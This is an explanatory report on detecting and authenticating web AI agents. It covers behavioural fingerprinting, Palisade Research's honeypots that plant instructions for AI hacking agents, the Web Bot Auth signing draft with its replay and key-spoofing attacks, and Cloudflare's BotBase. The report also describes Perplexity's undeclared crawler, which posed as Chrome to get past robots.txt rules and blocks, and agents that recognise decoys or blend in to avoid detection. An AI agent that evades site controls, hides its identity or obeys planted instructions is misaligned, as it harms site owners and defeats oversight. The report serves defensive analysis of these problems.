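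Switching to a different harness also reduced recognition of known models to near chance. Training on examples from both harnesses recovered most of the loss. Retraining takes seconds, but someone has to collect labelled examples of the new combination of model and harness. Random delays between actions made the original classifier less accurate but had little effect on one trained on delayed sessions.

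These results are compatible with those of Choudhary and colleagues because they concern different tasks. A detector may recognise a new agent as an agent if it runs on familiar automation software. Identifying which agent it is, or even noticing that it is new, is much harder.

Detection also takes time. Kang and colleagues identified six agents with 100% accuracy from complete visits, but report an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues needed about a minute of activity to get close to their best results. A minute is soon enough to stop someone from copying a whole catalogue, but a break-in attempt may need only one request.

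Anyone who runs a web page can use these methods, including people who want to attack agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile site could identify which model is visiting and then show it hidden instructions known to work on that model, or pages designed to run up the user's bill. An honest operator therefore has a reason to make its agents hard to recognise.

### Decoys for attackers

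A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so every visitor is suspect. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used honeypots to look for AI agents among ordinary hacking attempts. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten IP addresses, some under names that suggested government defence systems, and planted instructions for AI models in the text the servers displayed. In one, they wrote that a secret command would work if the visitor added the name of the first US president.

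An ordinary attack script cannot respond to that, but a human attacker can, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response time. Their own test agents typically replied in 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents, roughly one in a million. One of the eight took more than ten seconds between many of its commands and may well have been a person who chose to respond.

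Other published counts differ because the honeypot kept running. An earlier post, *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot*, reports 7,584,034 interactions and seven potential agents, plus one that passed both the instruction test and the speed test. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

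These are all minimum figures, because an agent that ignored the planted text was counted as an ordinary bot. The undercount has probably grown. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, and that attackers' agents can learn to recognise decoys. One attack tool identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when it did not.

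Pasquini and colleagues' own traps work without the agent having to obey any instructions hidden in them. A decoy service offers login details for other systems, but only to a visitor that first writes a short record of the change it wants to make, as a real service might require. Models word such records differently. Using this text and the model name that the service also asks for, the researchers picked out the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false model name did so, but their writing still helped to identify them. The method shows a defender which model carried out the attack but not who sent the agent, and many thousands of other people may be using the same model.

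### Recognising an agent is not recognising a rogue

Except for the honeypots, where any visitor is suspect, these experiments test whether a client is an agent, or which agent it is, but not whether it is legitimate. An agent buying a kettle and one stealing passwords may run the same model in the same browser through the same automation library, in which case their fingerprints match.

The site has to judge by conduct, as it does with a signed agent that misbehaves. Hundreds of failed logins, requests for files that only an administrator should know about, and database commands typed into a search box are all suspicious, whether they come from an agent or a person. Many cases are less clear. An agent that reads 5,000 product pages might be comparing prices for a shopper or copying the catalogue for a competitor, and the site can't tell which because it never sees what happens to the data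 afterwards.

Capable attackers can also avoid standing out. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect hostile agents to vary their methods, stay below alarm thresholds and blend in with legitimate agents on the same network.

### Ten million sessions and a hundred rogues

Even a very good detector of rogue agents would struggle with how rare they are. Suppose a large platform receives 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are rogue. Its detector catches 95% of the rogue sessions. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate sessions that it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Every day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that really are rogue, is

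95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If each alarm took five minutes to review, the platform would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would find one rogue session in every 106 they checked.

For half the alarms to be true, the detector could make only 95 false alarms among nearly 10 million legitimate sessions, a false positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. To be reasonably confident that a detector is this accurate, a tester would have to run it on more than 300,000 legitimate sessions without a false alarm. The test data of Wang and colleagues included about 110 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 3% of human sessions would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on that many.

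Precision measured in a laboratory can mislead for the same reason. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, a detector using only one measurement caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was still 33%, since a third of the test sessions came from agents. On the platform with 10 million sessions, flagging every session would catch all 100 rogues with a precision of 0.001%.

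One remedy is to add a second detector. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue for several layers of detection because no single method will be enough. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 rogue sessions and only 10 legitimate ones would fail both, and precision would rise to 90%. But the mistakes are usually related. Someone whose unusual browser sets off the first detector is quite likely to set off the second too, so the real gain would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

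Identification can help by reducing the number of sessions the detector has to examine. If the platform could set aside 9 million legitimate sessions because it knows who runs those agents, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and precision would rise to about 9%. This works only if no rogue agent is among the 9 million. If half of the rogue sessions came from known companies, as OpenAI's did, the detector would never examine that half. It would catch about 48 of the 100 rogue sessions, with a precision of about 4.5%.

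### Slow, challenge, limit or block

With precision this low, blocking every flagged session would be reckless. Sites can choose milder responses when they are unsure.

| Response | Effect on a rogue agent | Cost to a legitimate visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the connection | Hampers mass copying and password guessing, but hardly affects a single harmful request | A few seconds per page |
| Set a challenge | Stops simple scripts, while some agents pass | A little effort, or exclusion for someone who cannot do the puzzle |
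| Limit the session to reading | Prevents posting and buying, but not copying | The user has to finish the job by hand |
| Block | Ends the visit, until the agent returns under another identity | Loss of the service |

Defenders of automated detection can reply that graded responses reduce the harm done by errors. They have a good case when the response is a delay. Ten thousand false alarms a day that each delay someone by five seconds add up to about 14 hours a day across the whole platform, which is a small loss if the delays also slow down password guessing.

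The detector's errors are not spread randomly across visitors. If they were, a 0.1% error rate would affect a person with ten sessions a day about once every 100 days, and they would barely notice. But if the same 0.1% of visitors trigger the detector every time, they face the delay or the puzzle on every visit, and probably on other sites that use the same detector.

Behavioural detection is likely to mistake some disabled people for agents. Someone who uses voice control or a keyboard instead of a mouse may click without any pointer path, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much as agents do. Kang and colleagues note that some agents also read pages through the accessibility tree, a description of a page's buttons and headings that browsers provide for software such as screen readers. A screen reader may read out a hidden form field meant as a trap for agents. Choudhary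 and colleagues used mouse-only recordings, which include nobody who browses by keyboard. A picture puzzle keeps a blind visitor out just as a block does, and by 2026 some agents could solve puzzles that such a visitor cannot.

People who use privacy tools have a similar problem. Some privacy browsers deliberately report false or standard settings, which can produce the same kind of odd combination that exposed the agents in stealth mode. VPN users can also have a bad reputation because of other people who used the same IP address.

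Small operators suffer because detectors rely on reputation. One of the Cloudflare tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested even let in cURL, a simple download program that openly identifies itself, apparently because the requests came from a university. The tool acts only on traffic from known data centres, where a student or start-up with an honest agent is likely to rent a machine. A student whose agent gets blocked probably can't telephone the security provider the way a large company can.

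Limiting what a flagged session can do is often the best compromise, particularly if the site asks for confirmation only before a payment or a post. The user of a wrongly flagged agent is then inconvenienced but can still use the service. Such limits do little for publishers, who may be harmed by the reading itself. Site owners also get poor feedback on whichever response they choose, because customers who face too many puzzles usually leave, and in the site's statistics they look the same as bots that gave up.

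## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their requests

An operator that wants sites to recognise its agents can have them sign each request, so that sites don't have to guess from screen size or mouse movement. Web Bot Auth, a draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describes how to do this. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 and now controls the text. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the IETF published that method in February 2024.

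### A signed request, line by line

The operator first generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. This file, the key directory, can list several keys, each with start and end dates for its validity. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, the key is valid for 30 days and sites may keep a copy of the file for one day.

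The agent looking for a kettle might then send the request below. It follows the layout of the draft's sample, but the values are invented and the key identifier and signature are shortened.

```
GET /kettles?max_price=40 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796126400;
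                 expires=1796137200;
                 keyid="x7Qm2f...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rk9wT3...:
```

The first two lines are the same as in an unsigned request. The other three headers are new:

- `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the operator publishes its keys.
- `Signature-Input` begins with the parts of the request that the signature covers. Here these are the host name (`@authority`, so shop.example) and the Signature-Agent address.
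- `created` is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one falls on 1 December 2026 at 12:00 UTC.
- `expires` is 10,800 seconds later, so the signature is good for three hours.
- `keyid` is a short code computed from the public key, which shows the shop which key in the directory to use.
- `tag` marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth one, since the same headers can carry signatures made for other purposes.
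- `Signature` holds the signature itself.

The agent doesn't sign the request as a whole. It writes out the covered parts and the settings as a short text, and signs that:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796126400; ...
```

The shop's server fetches the directory from agent.example, picks out the key that matches `keyid`, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the host name, the address or the expiry time along the way, the texts differ and the check fails. The server can use its stored copy of the directory for later requests. Many sites will leave all of this to a company such as Cloudflare that already filters their traffic.

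Until the server has fetched the directory and found a matching key, the address is only a claim, like a user-agent string. After that, the shop can log, limit, allow or block the address as it now does with IP addresses. If the directory is offline and the shop has no copy, the request counts as "unverified". Meunier and Major advise sites to treat that status as one clue among others, not as a failed check.

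Fetching a file from an address chosen by a stranger carries some risk, because an attacker could name an enormous file or a machine inside the shop's own network. Meunier and Major recommend limiting size and time and blocking private network addresses, and they forbid the server to follow redirects automatically.

### Changing keys

Operators should replace their keys regularly in case one leaks. An operator keeps its reputation when it changes keys, because the shop records each visit under the address and not under the key. Suppose ExampleAgent's key expires on the 30th. The operator adds a new key to the directory on the 25th, alongside the old one. By the 26th, every site that keeps its copy of the directory for a day will have both keys, so the agent can switch to the new one. The operator later removes the old key.

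A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to announce that a key is no longer good. The operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for saved copies to expire. A shop that fetched its copy a minute before the removal will accept the stolen key for almost another day. Short-lived signatures don't help much, since someone with the key can keep making new ones.

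The server must also look up each key by its address and code together. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at rogue.example, and the shop fetches it and stores it by its code alone. The attacker then sends a request that gives agent.example as its address but is signed with the rogue key. The server finds the code, the check succeeds, and the shop records a visit from ExampleAgent. Meunier and Major point out that the real operator cannot detect or stop this, because the shop never fetches the real directory. A server that looks up both address and code finds no such key under agent.example and rejects the claim.

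An attacker can also copy ExampleAgent's public key into the directory at rogue.example. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at a working group meeting in November 2025 that anyone can host anyone's public key. The copy is of little use under the adopted draft. The attacker cannot sign without the private key, and every genuine signature covers the address agent.example, so changing the address makes the signature invalid.

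### Replaying a copied signature

The sample signature covers the host name but not the page, so it is valid for any request to shop.example until it expires. Anyone who copies the headers can carry out a replay attack by attaching them to a different request, such as a bulk download of the catalogue or a fake review, and the shop will attribute that request to ExampleAgent.

Encryption hides the headers from anyone watching the network, so a thief would have to get them at one end, for example from the shop's logs, the company that filters its traffic, or the user's computer if the agent runs there. The copied headers work only at that shop. They let the thief pass as the agent but don't include the user's login, so the main victims are the shop and the agent's operator, whose reputation suffers.

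An operator can narrow what a thief can do by covering more of the request.

| What the signature covers | What a copy still allows until it expires |
|---|---|
| Host name | Any request to that site |
| Host name and method | Any request of the same type, such as reading any page |
| Host name, method and path | The same page with different search terms |
| Method and full address | The same address, with different content if the request submits any |
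| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Only an exact repeat |

The digest is a short code computed from the content of a request, such as the details of an order. Without it, a thief who copies the signature on an order for one kettle could use it to order ten. Meunier and Major leave it optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Covering the full address also has a drawback, because some intermediaries rearrange its search terms, which breaks the signature.

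Expiry also limits the damage from a copied signature. At ten requests a second, someone who copied the sample signature immediately could send 108,000 requests before it expired. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours, which would allow 864,000. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, or 600 requests, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before, Rijo reports. To stop exact repeats, a site can ask for a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and refuse any nonce it has already seen. A large site would then need all its servers to share one up-to-date record of nonces, which the draft does not require.

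Patton, also of Cloudflare, and Hoyland worried that signatures alone might not be secure enough for this purpose. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. The adopted draft omits this. Its signatures can pass through a filtering company and still be verified by the site behind it, which would be difficult if they depended on a connection that ends at the filter.

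### What a valid signature proves

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request, but not who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't prove that the key holder sent the request, which may be a replay, or that the uncovered parts are genuine. Fetching the directory confirms only that whoever controls the address vouches for the key. A fraudster who registers a domain resembling a famous company's can sign valid requests from it.

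Two parties can sign the same request, for instance when Alice's agent visits an online shop through a cloud browser run by another company. The agent signs first, and the browser company adds a signature that covers the agent's. The shop then knows that the browser company forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Under the draft, an operator can't escape a bad reputation by changing what follows the question mark in its address, because `keys.json?1` and `keys.json?2` count as the same address. But each subdomain counts separately, and a domain's owner can create thousands of them for free. A site could block the whole domain, but on a hosting service that gives every customer a subdomain, this would block the other customers too.

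Rogue agents can also leave their requests unsigned. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and bots have none.

Signatures would probably not have prevented the OpenAI incidents. Even if OpenAI had signed all its agents' traffic, a 25-year-old wiki would not have checked the signatures. The agents that probed the US Department of Education worked through a Portuguese web archive, so their signatures would have reached the archive but not the department. But a signature in the wiki's logs would have linked the posts to OpenAI far more firmly than names like "OpenAIResearcher" did.

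### The working group and its critics

Meunier (2025) introduced the first two drafts to the IETF's web engineers on 15 May 2025. The agenda for a preliminary meeting in July listed speakers from Cloudflare, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI to present their uses for the idea (IETF, 2025). The IETF formed the working group on 23 October.

The working group's charter, in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers search and AI-training crawlers, web archivers, link checkers and AI agents that act for users. It excludes verifying users' identities, tracking bots' reputations and distinguishing non-participating bots from people, so catching rogue agents that don't identify themselves was never the group's aim. The charter also requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web.

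That last point dominated the group's meeting in Montréal on 4 November. The minutes from the IETF (2025) record that Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and wanted to define the problem and use cases first. Campbell also thought that mutual TLS, where the client proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection, would take fewer resources. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals to revisit the purpose of the work. David Schinazi, one of the two chairs, conceded that perhaps they had "jumped the gun" and heard that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

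Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without picking out individual bots, and to preserve anonymous browsing. Alissa Cooper asked whether a bot's identity was only a poor proxy for its behaviour. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that checks what price a shop shows an anonymous visitor, run by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or block it. Gillmor also feared that sites would still try to block bots and bots would still try to evade them, so that the main result would be preferential access for well-resourced companies.

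Meunier replied that the work was also meant to get bots fair access. This argument is somewhat persuasive for small operators, who could build a reputation that they keep when they change cloud companies. Keys and a domain cost very little, but persuading sites to trust an unfamiliar address is harder and depends largely on who maintains the lists of trusted signers.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) later set out the purposes a site might have for authenticating bots, whether each requires knowing the real person or organisation behind a bot, and how disputed each one is.

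| A site's purpose | Needs a real-world identity? | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit floods of requests | No | Little |
| Control which bots get in | For lists of allowed or banned bots | Yes |
| Show bots different content | In most cases | Likely, if the bot has not agreed |
| Audit how bots behave | Not necessarily | No |
| Separate bots from people in statistics | No | No |
| Recognise services the site uses, such as uptime monitors | The bot must prove its identity | No, but possibly outside the charter |

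The two disputed purposes are also the ones for which a site most wants to know who is behind an unfamiliar bot. Meunier and Major include a similar list in the adopted draft and say the address alone is enough for both purposes. That is true once a site knows who owns the address, but the signature doesn't identify the owner.

Nottingham also reports a worry that a standard could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, but it also describes how a site can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. A site that did this to everything it took for a bot would produce the outcome the critics fear, and would turn the Consumer Reports bot away. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,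 argues more broadly in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet.

On its July 2026 agenda, the IETF (2026) allotted 40 minutes to the signature draft and 40 to an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. This proposal by Rescorla and Barnes (2026) would separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender.

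The group had planned to send two specifications to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, by April 2026. One was for authentication and the other for conveying more information about a bot. Operational guidance was due in August. The group missed all three dates because it had no documents of its own until it adopted the signature draft in September. The proposal for conveying more information, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), was still the work of individual authors in June.

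Web Bot Auth remains a draft after the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The adopted version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes identifying AI agents as a recurring theme of the meeting, but the sessions Flanagan highlights belonged to other groups. One of these groups, OAuth, works on how users let software act on their accounts, and a preliminary session called AUDIT covered delegation to agents and tracing their actions. Much of the interest therefore seems to be in questions that Web Bot Auth doesn't address. Rijo also reports that a new coalition with unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF.

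### Who signs today

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before there was a standard. Cloudflare started accepting signatures as a way to verify bots on 1 July 2025, almost four months before the working group existed, and Visa and Mastercard have since built payment protocols on the same foundation. Because adoption began this early, some agents still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header, which the adopted draft lets sites accept.

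Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which browses for users, and calls the signing experimental. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service where customers run their own agents, but it uses one key for the whole service. A site can therefore tell that a visitor comes from AgentCore but not which customer sent it, a problem that shared IP addresses also cause. Amazon plans to offer a separate key for each customer.

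Meta is the most recent large company known to have started signing requests. Around 12 October 2026, it began signing some requests from its Muse agent and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the signatures and found them on only a few requests.

It is harder to establish which large operators do not sign at all. Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity are missing from the signers Rijo listed in September, but this is weak evidence that they don't sign, since a company can start signing quietly, as Meta did.

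Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, so a shop cannot reject an unsigned request in that name as a fake. Google advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and the domain names registered for them, and to treat signatures as a supplement. If an operator announced a date after which all its agents' requests would be signed, sites could safely refuse unsigned requests in those agents' names from then on.

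## Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and agents

A shop can check a signature to confirm that a request comes from agent.example, but it still has to find out who runs agent.example and decide whether to let the request in. Few site owners have time to research hundreds of bots. Cloudflare does this research for its customers and keeps a directory that works as a private agent registry. The directory links each bot's identifiers to an operator, and Cloudflare's security products use it to sort traffic. Since July 2026, the database behind it has been called BotBase.

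Cloudflare's older directory held only bots that the company considered good, but Lee and Elmore explain that BotBase can also track badly behaved ones. Cloudflare's approval is a separate status, "Verified", which a bot can lose while staying in BotBase.

### How an operator applies

The operator fills in a form on Cloudflare's dashboard. *BotBase for Operators* (Laxman) describes the version Cloudflare launched on 28 August 2026. The operator selects one or more behaviours for the bot, such as indexing pages for search, acting for a user or training models. The operator also declares how the bot uses what it reads, with options that range from storing nothing, through quoting and linking, to reproducing pages in full. Finally, the operator states whether it runs the bot for itself or provides a platform that carries other people's requests.

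The operator then has to prove the bot's identity. Cloudflare's current rules, *Verified bots*, accept a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an address. Software tests this proof and checks that the bot does not duplicate an existing entry or use an overlapping user-agent string. A bot that passes can enter the directory immediately, and Cloudflare's staff review the doubtful cases. They used to review every submission by hand, but the yearly number of new bots has grown about sevenfold since 2023.

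These checks are much better at testing identity than purpose. Software can confirm that an operator holds a key, but not that a bot declared as a search crawler never supplies training data. None of the automatic checks Laxman lists tests the operator's legal name either, so someone who follows a listing to find the operator may get little more than a working email address.

Operators had complained that the old process was opaque. They can now see whether a submission is waiting, accepted or rejected, and can edit it when their addresses or keys change. Laxman writes that they can also see why a submission was rejected, but a Cloudflare help page says the dashboard does not show the reason and refers operators to customer support.

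A verified bot must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and not evade site owners' preferences. Cloudflare can remove a bot whose traffic does not match its stated purpose, whose listed addresses also carry other traffic, or whose operator leaves security holes unpatched.

### Verified bots and signed agents

In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate class for "signed agents". A verified bot at that time worked for its operator, as OpenAI's crawler GPTBot does when it collects pages. A signed agent took its instructions from end users, and the platform it ran on signed its requests. The first four Cloudflare named were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the cloud browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

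Cloudflare's own Browser Rendering service, which gives customers a browser in the cloud, could not be a verified bot because the customers decide where it goes. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but did qualify, because Cloudflare directs the scanner's traffic and gives it its own signature.

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare dropped its separate class for signed agents and made them Verified too. A label now marks each entry as "direct" or "intermediary". A site owner may trust the company behind an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it, a problem Cloudflare calls transitive trust. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) proposes that intermediaries add a line such as `Forwarded: for="openai"` to each request, naming the party they are acting for. Intermediaries write that line themselves, so the site has to trust the intermediary to name the right party.

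Some services would be hard to label. The Portuguese web archive that OpenAI's agents used to reach the US Department of Education runs its own software. But its page-saving feature fetches pages for anyone who asks, so a site that admitted the archive would also have admitted the agents.

### What a listing changes

Until July 2026, Cloudflare's basic bot protection let every Verified bot through by default. Now it lets a Verified bot through only if the site's setting for that type of bot allows it. Site owners can allow agents, block them on pages with advertisements or block them everywhere. The protection still blocks unverified bots by default.

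A listed shopping agent can therefore reach shops that allow agents but would have blocked it as an unknown bot. Listing also makes the agent easy to refuse, so on sites that block agents it does worse than an unlisted one that passes for a person using Chrome. Being listed is worthwhile only if enough sites want agents and Cloudflare catches enough of the agents that hide. Cloudflare calls losing trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". That is probably true for a large search crawler, but an attacker who uses a new name every day has no trusted status to lose.

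### The Perplexity test

Perplexity's service answers questions by looking things up on the web. In 2025, some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they had forbidden it to in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company tested the complaint. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily find. Their robots.txt files forbade all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their content in detail.

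After a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from a client that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac. The client used IP addresses missing from Perplexity's published list, and switched addresses and networks when blocked. Across its whole network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped after reading robots.txt, and also stopped when Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page. Cloudflare took Perplexity off the verified list and added the undeclared crawler to its blocking rules.

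Perplexity replied that the fetches served users who had asked questions, and that Cloudflare had attributed other parties' traffic to it. The test fits the claim about users rather well, since the pages were fetched only after somebody had asked about them, but the claim does not explain why a blocked visitor returned identifying itself as Chrome. Misattribution is a better objection to the daily totals, because Cloudflare identified the hidden crawler with machine learning and network signals that outsiders cannot check, and it could have mistakenly counted similar browsers run by other companies. It is a weak objection to the test, because text from an unlisted page appeared in Perplexity's own answers.

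Companies still disagree about whether robots.txt should bind an agent that a user has sent. In December 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the client that had passed Cloudflare's test four months earlier. OpenAI reasoned that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling, which is close to Perplexity's position. Cloudflare disagrees and requires user-driven agents to obey the file. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity centres on a related dispute, over whether an agent must identify itself.

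### Checking bots after they are listed

Cloudflare removed Perplexity in a one-off decision after complaints. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, introduces a system that continues to monitor bots after approval. The system checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and how it responds to error 429, "Too Many Requests", which a server sends when a client makes requests too quickly. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026) adds that the system records whether the bot then slows down, pauses or continues at the same rate.

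The results place each bot in a "trust band", a range that reflects its conduct over time, so a single bad request should not matter much. Bots that keep ignoring the rules drop to lower bands. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how far a bot may fall before they treat its traffic differently. Cloudflare already runs the system internally but has given no date for either step. Until then, the main penalty is still losing Verified status.

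Rijo suggests that such a system could in principle have caught Perplexity earlier. That seems doubtful if the system watches only traffic that carries the bot's name. Firewall rules were stopping Perplexity's declared crawlers, and the requests that evaded those rules were labeled as coming from Chrome. Cloudflare would still have had to trace those requests to Perplexity by other means before it could lower Perplexity's band.

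Both measures also concern which pages a bot fetches and how fast. A listed agent that posted fake reviews at a modest pace, on pages that robots.txt allows, would keep a good record. OpenAI's agents wrote about 13,000 posts on DSEWiki in their busiest week, but that is little more than one a minute and would not necessarily trigger a 429 response on an ordinary server. Cloudflare also cannot see what a bot does on sites outside its network, or what an operator does with pages after collecting them.

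Intermediaries such as cloud browsers are even harder to score. If one user in 10,000 attacks sites through the service, its overall record hardly changes, but if enough users misbehave to lower its band, the others may lose access too.

### The gatekeeper objection

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects that one company both decides which signers get the widely trusted label and sells the protection that uses it. Digital Matters' *BotBase* (2026) calls the directory an admissions process and notes that Cloudflare now writes robots.txt files as well. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync, which is on by default for new customers, generates the file from the site's dashboard settings. Cloudflare can therefore write a site's rules, judge which bots obey them and sell the tool that blocks the rest. It also lists its own products in the directory. Outsiders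 would find it hard to tell if Cloudflare had favoured anyone, though none of this shows that it has.

Small operators have had the clearest reason to object to the directory. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare could not otherwise find the bot in its sampled data. A student's shopping agent making 50 requests a day could not qualify, and default blocks on unverified bots would have made it harder to reach 1,000. The rules no longer state a minimum, so this part of the objection may be out of date.

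Large companies have more bargaining power. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, site owners who blocked AI training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, which collect pages for both search and training. In August it offered such crawlers a way to keep their access. Cloudflare's *Say it once* sets four conditions:

- The bot respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
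- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator shows which pages it made available for training, along with data on search results.
- The operator can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced on 15 September an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which own the three crawlers. The conditions are useful to publishers but would be expensive for a new search company to meet. PPC Land wrote in August that no major operator yet offered the page-by-page reporting.

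For some researchers, the difficulty is having to declare themselves at all, as with the Consumer Reports price-checking bot. If such a bot stays unlisted, it may soon receive deliberately false content, such as fake prices, through a planned option that Lee and Elmore describe. This would be worse than a block, because a blocked researcher at least knows that data is missing, while one who receives fake prices might publish them.

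It is unclear whether archives can be Verified. Cloudflare's rules name the Internet Archive as an example of a verified archiver, but the July announcement says that bots that reproduce content in full cannot be Verified, and that is what archives are for. Cloudflare may have had AI answers in mind when it wrote that rule. A speaker on Cloudflare TV (2025) was more encouraging, saying that a site owner can use the public key of an archive, apparently the Internet Archive, to recognise it and give it content for free.

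Cloudflare mainly replies that each site owner decides which bots to admit. Laxman repeats this, and even customers on the free plan can change the settings for search, agent and training bots. The company also points to open standards, since anyone can check a Web Bot Auth signature without using Cloudflare. *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* describes the company's principles for good bots as a starting point that needs input from others.

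Site owners have real control, but many will probably keep the default. Open signatures let a competitor identify the same agents, but they don't provide an independent judgment of which ones deserve access. Cloudflare concedes that its system of trust may extend only to "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

### A registry format for others to use

Other organisations could offer that second opinion if they could easily publish their own lists. Cloudflare and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore proposed a common format for such lists in October 2025, as Rijo reports in *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier have since developed it as an internet draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026).

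Each operator publishes a Signature Agent Card, a short file that software can read. A card for the kettle-buying agent might contain:

```
{
  "client_name": "ExampleAgent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@agent.example"],
  "expected-user-agent": "Mozilla/5.0 ExampleAgent",
  "rfc9309-compliance": ["User-Agent", "Disallow"],
  "trigger": "fetcher",
  "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps",
  "jwks_uri": "https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory"
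}
```

The compliance line lists the robots.txt instructions the agent follows. "Fetcher" means that a user starts each request, whereas a crawler works on its own. The next line gives the expected traffic, here an average of ten requests a second, and the last gives the location of the agent's public keys. Every field is optional, but a card must have at least one.

A registry is then a text file with the address of one card on each line. Anyone can host one on a web server or a code-sharing site. For example, a library association could list archives, and a consumer group could list price-checking bots, perhaps behind a login so that shops cannot read the list. A registry can also notify subscribers when it adds or removes an agent, so that sites can drop a bad one without waiting for their next download. The notice gives the agent's address and the change, but not the reason for it.

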